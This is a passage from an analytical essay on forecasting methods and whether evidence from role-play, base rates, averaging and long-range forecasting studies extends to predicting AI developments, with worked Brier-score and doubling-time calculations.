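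An attempt to repeat a study can also fail at an earlier step, reproducing its results. In forecasting research, reproducing a result means getting the same numbers from the same data and methods, while replicating it means reaching the same conclusion from new data. In *Reproducibility in Forecasting Research*, Boylan, Goodwin and colleagues (2015) tried to reproduce a 2003 paper on adjusting forecasts for the seasons that had won an award from the *International Journal of Forecasting*.

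Two teams separately tried to reproduce the paper's results, and one asked the original researchers for missing details. After three rounds, the teams' results roughly matched each other but were very different from the published ones. The paper had left out several details, such as how to set the starting values, and different software also gave slightly different answers. The teams confirmed the paper's main claim, that shrinking seasonal adjustments makes forecasts more accurate. But one of the two shrinking methods made long-range forecasts worse, where the paper had reported an improvement.

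The paper was about statistical forecasting. Most experiments on judgement are easier to recalculate because the result is a count of correct answers, but they can still contain mistakes, such as the overstated gain that Dana and colleagues reported for traders' beliefs.

Replicating a judgement experiment is harder, because researchers need new participants and preferably new events. For role-play, Green put the conflict descriptions online, along with the game theorists' explanations of their forecasts, and his article describes how he briefed the players. Any university department with a few hundred willing students could repeat the experiment. No outside team seems to have done so, and the cost and lack of reward are more likely reasons than missing instructions.

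### Beating the weakest rival

Most of the large gains are over unaided judgement, which is a fair comparison in one respect, because most organisations use it. Green cites a 1987 survey of 59 practitioners in which 85 percent said their organisations used expert opinion to forecast competitors' actions. Only 8 percent reported using formal game theory and 7 percent role-play.

Green scored unaided forecasts one person at a time, while each role-play forecast needed nearly five people. An organisation with five people could instead ask them to vote. In the nurses' dispute, 68 percent of the unaided students were right, so a majority of five would be right about 81 percent of the time. That nearly matches role-play's 82 percent and takes much less effort. In the artists' protest, only 5 percent of individuals were right, so a vote would do even worse than one person. Role-play's advantage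 over a vote is therefore probably smaller than its reported advantage over individuals on easy conflicts, and larger on hard ones. A manager most needs to know which kind of conflict they face.

The comparison between game theorists and students has a similar problem, because the two groups differed in age and experience as well as knowledge of game theory. Armstrong suggested sending the same conflicts to 474 adults with backgrounds like the game theorists' but no training in the theory. If they did as well as the game theorists, that training would not explain the game theorists' small lead on the first six conflicts.

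A method's lead usually shrinks when it is compared with a stronger method. Delphi clearly beats simple averaging but has no lead over nominal groups. Weighted polls beat an ordinary play-money market by more than they beat Hanson's better-designed one. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters easily beat the public but only matched the experts.

Role-play and structured analogies have hardly been tested against strong alternatives. None of the studies in the table compares either method with a prediction market, a prediction poll or a base rate. Role-play's 62 percent is well above the 46 percent for structured analogies on the same eight conflicts, but the role-players were students, the others were experts, and nobody assigned them to the methods at random.

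The base rate would be the easiest of these to add. For each conflict, a researcher who didn't know the outcome could look up how similar disputes had ended. If four out of five past nurses' strikes ended as this one did, a forecaster who used only that base rate would have done almost as well as 22 groups of role-players.

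## Which findings extend to forecasting new AI developments

Apparently nobody has tested role-play or structured analogies on an AI question. Polls, markets and expert panels have a record on AI, but it covers only a few years, all with fast progress. Choosing a method for AI questions based on the older experiments therefore means assuming that their results transfer. That assumption is much safer for a dispute between a government and an AI laboratory, which is a lot like the conflicts Green's students role-played, than for the state of AI in 2060, which is unlike anything in the experiments.

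### Decisions by a few parties

The case for using role-play to forecast disputes over AI is only moderate, but it is the best among the untested uses of the older methods. Suppose a government wants a laboratory to delay its next model, the laboratory refuses, and they have a month to settle. Like the nurses' dispute, this has two sides, a few possible outcomes and a deadline, and each side's next move depends on the other's last one. Role-play beat unaided judgement on every conflict that Green compared, and it is not obvious that bargaining changes when the product is software. However, this evidence comes from a handful of conflicts and one small circle of researchers. An AI dispute may also depend on what a model can do, which the person writing the role descriptions may not know.

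The closest precedent is the Panalba case, in which neither Upjohn's real board nor any of the 83 role-played ones withdrew the drug.

People who work on AI policy use role-play too, but mostly for teaching. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, review 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn covers two years, and in it a team writes up to two policy actions in its own words and divides its research effort among technologies. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. Most games continue until at least one team can deploy AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

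When research was public, the companies almost always raced one another. In the few games where players agreed to slow down, at least one team usually cheated. At the end, no team held back the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

Counting outcomes as Armstrong does would turn that last result into a forecast that laboratories will almost certainly not hold back, and Panalba makes that forecast more believable. But the 43 games are not independent tests, because the same three people helped design the game, ran the sessions, ruled on the players' actions and wrote the paper. They also acknowledge pushing the stories in particular directions. The rules set conditions for winning, and the game had a last turn, whereas real companies have to live with what happens afterwards.

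Apparently nobody has scored the AI role-play game Intelligence Rising, or any similar exercise, against actual events. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compare the game with later developments only informally. They had made AI progress in the game faster than they expected, so that players would experience large changes, and the faster pace turned out to be more accurate. This is not evidence that role-play improves forecasts, because the designers chose the pace before anyone played. They also built the game around large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and so missed how much start-ups would lead the field.

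The opening turns of the oldest games should cover years that have now passed, so someone may still be able to check them properly against what governments and companies did. However, facilitators filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games.

The game's developers claim less for it than some of its admirers do. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) called the method promising for exploring possible futures and for training. CSER, the Cambridge research centre where part of the work took place, says on its *Intelligence Rising* web page that the purpose is to let decision-makers stress-test their assumptions. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) went further and reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition, but players racing under the game's rules cannot validate a prediction that real companies will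 race.

*Midway to Milliseconds* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) offers a better argument for such games. Between the world wars, US naval officers learned from wargames that aircraft carriers could fight independently of the battle line, and this helped them at Midway. The example shows that practice can be valuable, but it is a single success, and people remember it because the lesson proved right.

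AI systems could replace the players, which would make a scored test cheaper, but recent experiments have had other aims. George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an Arctic wargame that tested whether AI could play an adversary in a way that helps planners. An adversary can help planners without behaving as the real one would. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) studies how language models cooperate and fight in repeated games, and its main aim is not to show that they behave like real states.

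### Quantities with a history

For benchmark scores and revenue, we have direct evidence from forecasts of AI. The median forecasts for 2025 were fairly close on benchmarks but too low by almost half on revenue. In the most similar older experiment, by Graefe and Armstrong, students estimated a percentage from an earlier figure, and the choice of method made little difference. For AI, the assumed growth rate probably matters far more than how a group combines its estimates.

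The growth rate depends on which past data the forecaster uses. Goodwin and Wright (2010) point out in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* that only recent data may be relevant when an industry is changing, but that forecasters who rely on them may be reacting to noise.

Forecasts of when AI will automate coding can move by more than a year within months. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has tracked the dates given by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*. By January 2026, Lifland's median date had slipped to early 2032 and Kokotajlo's to late 2029. In April, both moved about a year and a half earlier, partly because METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5.

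Suppose a forecaster starts from METR's February 2026 estimate of 12 hours and asks when the horizon will reach a working year of 2,000 hours. That takes

log₂(2,000 / 12) = 7.4 doublings

or about 41 months at the slower rate and 30 months at the faster one. Starting from 66 hours, the top of METR's range for the same model, would save another 10 months at the faster rate. Averaging many people's forecasts would not remove these differences, because most of them would be looking at the same METR data.

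A good record one year ahead is therefore fair evidence about the next year, and poor evidence about the next five.

### Events that have never happened

The base rate for a new event depends on which past events count as similar. For a Millennium Prize solution by 2030, the base rate was 19 or 4 percent, depending on whether it included the years before the prize existed.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, faced the same problem with nuclear weapons. In 1988 and again in 1997, people forecast which of 21 candidate countries would openly become nuclear powers. Five of the 42 entries on the two lists did so within 25 years (India once, Pakistan and North Korea twice each), a base rate of 12 percent. If the lists had included all of the roughly 200 countries, the rate would have been about 1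 percent. Neither figure is a good forecast for Pakistan, which had a weapons programme and a hostile neighbour with the same ambitions. A narrower reference class would fit Pakistan better but would contain hardly any cases.

Goodwin and Wright give several reasons why standard methods fail on rare events. There may be too few past cases, or conditions may have changed since they occurred, and a short record is unlikely to include the most extreme outcomes. A statistical model may also assume the wrong distribution. Many financial models assume that changes in share prices follow a bell curve, which would make the 1987 stock market crash, a fall of 20 standard deviations, practically impossible. People also make mistakes when they see causes in mere correlations, give too much weight to what comes easily to mind, and keep looking at a problem the way their profession taught them.

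None of the methods Goodwin and Wright review avoids all of these problems. Structured analogies make good use of a few past cases, but they may distract experts from outcomes that didn't occur in any of those cases. In a Delphi panel, someone who sees a danger can explain it to the others, but most real panels exchange only numbers. Prediction markets respond quickly to news, but traders can't bet on an event that nobody has thought of.

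Scenario planning, in which managers write several stories about the future instead of forecasting it, can also miss major events. Goodwin and Wright describe an exercise at a large European bank's mortgage business a few months before the US sub-prime crisis. The directors identified nothing that could lead to such a crisis, and the bank was considering taking on more sub-prime loans.

Goodwin and Wright overstate their evidence when they write that the experts in Tetlock's earlier study of political forecasts did worse than chance. Tetlock and colleagues reject that reading but agree that the experts struggled to beat simple extrapolation.

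Goodwin and Wright advise organisations to prepare for surprises by choosing plans that are flexible, diversified and insurable. They also suggest giving Delphi panellists roles, such as pessimist or provocateur, so that somebody always challenges the majority. This is sensible, but the experiments they cite tested group decisions rather than forecasts.

Another technique they discuss suits some AI questions better. A forecaster can break a rare event into more ordinary steps, estimate the chance of each, and multiply. Splitting the Millennium question into a solution and its official recognition would have shown what forecasters disagreed about. Tetlock and colleagues give a similar example about North Korea, set in 1997. One person gives the government a 20 percent chance of surviving, and a 90 percent chance of building a bomb if it does. Another gives it a 90 percent chance of surviving,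 and a 20 percent chance of building a bomb if it does. Both put the chance that it survives and builds a bomb at 18 percent, though they disagree about each step.

Some people would object that every event is new in some way. The mayor's bus strike would be the first by these drivers over this pay offer, but a table of past strikes still helps to forecast it. Goodwin and Wright cite Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's argument that people tend to see their own problem as unique and dismiss comparisons as superficial. In one study they mention, more than 80 percent of entrepreneurs put their chance of success at 70 percent or higher, although as few as 33 percent of new businesses survive. Similarly, an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was unprecedented, but it was not the first time AI had reached a milestone years earlier than most forecasters expected.

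The objection is correct that novelty alone does not make an event unforecastable, but a forecaster still needs a way to choose which description to use. Almost anyone would compare a bus strike with other bus strikes. People thought of the description "AI milestones that came early" after several had done so, and it leaves out the milestones that AI has not reached. To use it fairly, a forecaster would have to list milestones in advance and count the failures too. Ajeya Cotra made such a list of ten tasks for 2026, and by August about as many had happened as the forecasts implied. That is encouraging, but it is one person's list for part of one year.

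Counting the failures also matters when comparing forecasters. TerraDaily's *Evaluating forecasts of extreme events* describes what the statistician Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma. If people judge forecasts only when a disaster has happened, the best strategy is to predict disaster every time. The same problem arises with breakthroughs. Suppose ten are possible this year and one happens. On the one that happened, a forecaster who gave each a 90 percent chance has a Brier score of 0.01, and a forecaster who gave each a 10 percent chance has a score of 0.81, where lower is better. Averaged over all ten, their scores are 0.73 and 0.09, so the second forecaster was far better. Ranking forecasters by the Riemann proof alone risks rewarding those who predict too many breakthroughs.

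So far no forecasting method has been scored on more than a few first-time technological events, and the case that any method's results elsewhere extend to new AI developments is weak.

### Outcomes decades away

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more, because the foundation Open Philanthropy used them in its grant-making. He found no study that had scored a large, varied set of these forecasts without serious flaws.

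Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not define "reliable". Few forecasters gave probabilities, and there is often no simple baseline to show how hard the questions were. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts and found it hard to learn from, for some of the same reasons. The Good Judgment Project avoided most of these flaws, but most of its forecasts looked only one to six months ahead.

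One reader commenting on the LessWrong post of *How feasible is long range forecasting* objected that the question is too general to have a yes-or-no answer. Tetlock and colleagues' results support that objection. They could score their 25-year forecasts once the last ones came due in 2022. The 13 forecasters in 1988 covered only nuclear weapons, while the 34 in 1997 also forecast which countries' borders would change. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

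The table gives their Brier scores. The forecasts in the base-rate column use frequencies that Tetlock and colleagues calculated afterwards, so nobody could have known them at the time.

| Question | Share that changed | Always "no change" | Always the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
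| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

People could forecast some things 25 years ahead. Experts gave an average probability of 72 percent to a country becoming a nuclear power within that time in cases where it did, and 9 percent in cases where it did not. On questions about borders, experts did no better than non-experts, and after 25 years both groups were only slightly better than the base rate.

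The experts' lead on nuclear weapons is less certain than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests. The significance test treats 126 combinations of country, starting year and time horizon as separate observations, but only three countries changed status, and two of them, India and Pakistan, tested their weapons within weeks of each other in 1998.

Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, so that forecasters had a chance of being right, and they concede that their questions were easy and came from a calm period. Assuming that most items would not change was a good starting point for a list of countries in 1997 but a bad one for AI benchmarks in 2022. The study shows that experts can sometimes forecast decades ahead when change is slow and its causes are well understood. Neither condition holds for AI, so the study gives little reason to trust anyone's forecast of AI in 2050.

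Their forecasts of nuclear war show how much a long record can depend on a single event. In 1997, experts on nuclear weapons put the chance of such a war within ten years at 5 percent, and the other forecasters at 13 percent. There was no war, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with 0.85 against 0.73 for the others.

The experts' better record also did not help in judging longer-range forecasts, because the two groups gave almost the same chance of nuclear war within 100 years, 40 and 42 percent. In the 2022 tournament, too, accuracy on near-term questions was not a useful guide to whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

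The study does offer a check that anyone can apply to a long-range AI forecast. If an event has a probability f in each period, and the periods are independent, its probability over T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A constant 10 percent chance every five years adds up to 41 percent over 25 years. Most of Tetlock's forecasters who started at 10 percent or more raised their estimates for later dates by less than the same calculation implies. A forecaster can have a good reason to do this, such as expecting the danger to fall, but should be able to say what it is.

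### Rankings without accuracy

AI questions may be harder than questions about oil prices or elections, which would make every method less accurate, but the methods could still rank in the same order. If so, people could use the older experiments to choose a method without assuming it will be as accurate on AI questions.

For averaging, part of this argument is mathematical. The average Brier score of a group's members equals the score of their mean forecast plus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose three people give an event chances of 10, 20 and 60 percent, and it happens. Their scores are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16 (lower is better), an average of 0.54. Their mean forecast of 30 percent scores 0.49, and the difference is the variance. Since variance is never negative, the mean forecast can't score worse than the members' average, whatever the subject. Tetlock and colleagues found that averaging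 enough forecasts beat the typical forecaster on both subjects and at every time horizon, and helped most at 25 years.

Even with this guarantee, the forecast can be bad. In the example, the mean scores 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 that someone with no knowledge would have scored by saying 50 percent. Averaging improved accuracy on the mixed questions of the 2022 tournament, but it could not correct the AI forecasts because nearly everyone had guessed too low.

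More elaborate formulas can be less accurate than simple averaging. The last step of the Good Judgment Project's formula pushes the average forecast away from 50 percent, which helps only when the average is on the right side of 50. LEAP's median expert gave AI a 20 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2030. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5, the project's setting, lowers that to 11 percent. If AI does solve one by then, the Brier score worsens from 0.64 to 0.79. In Tetlock's long-range data, a complex formula did best at 5 and 10 years, but simple averaging was slightly better at 25 years.

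Rankings of forecasters transfer less reliably from one subject to another. Thirty-four people forecast both nuclear weapons and borders in 1997, and the specialists beat the rest on only one of the two subjects. Superforecasters led on geopolitical questions but did worse than AI experts on the AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament.

Whether a forecasting method's advantage extends to AI probably depends on whether the cause of that advantage is still present. Averaging forecasts works because people make individual errors, which they do on every subject. Superforecasters may have been more accurate partly because they expected slow change, an assumption that did not suit AI in 2022. If role-play works because each side reacts to the other, it should also help forecast a dispute between a laboratory and a government. There is no reason to expect it to help forecast a benchmark score, which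 does not depend on two sides reacting to each other.
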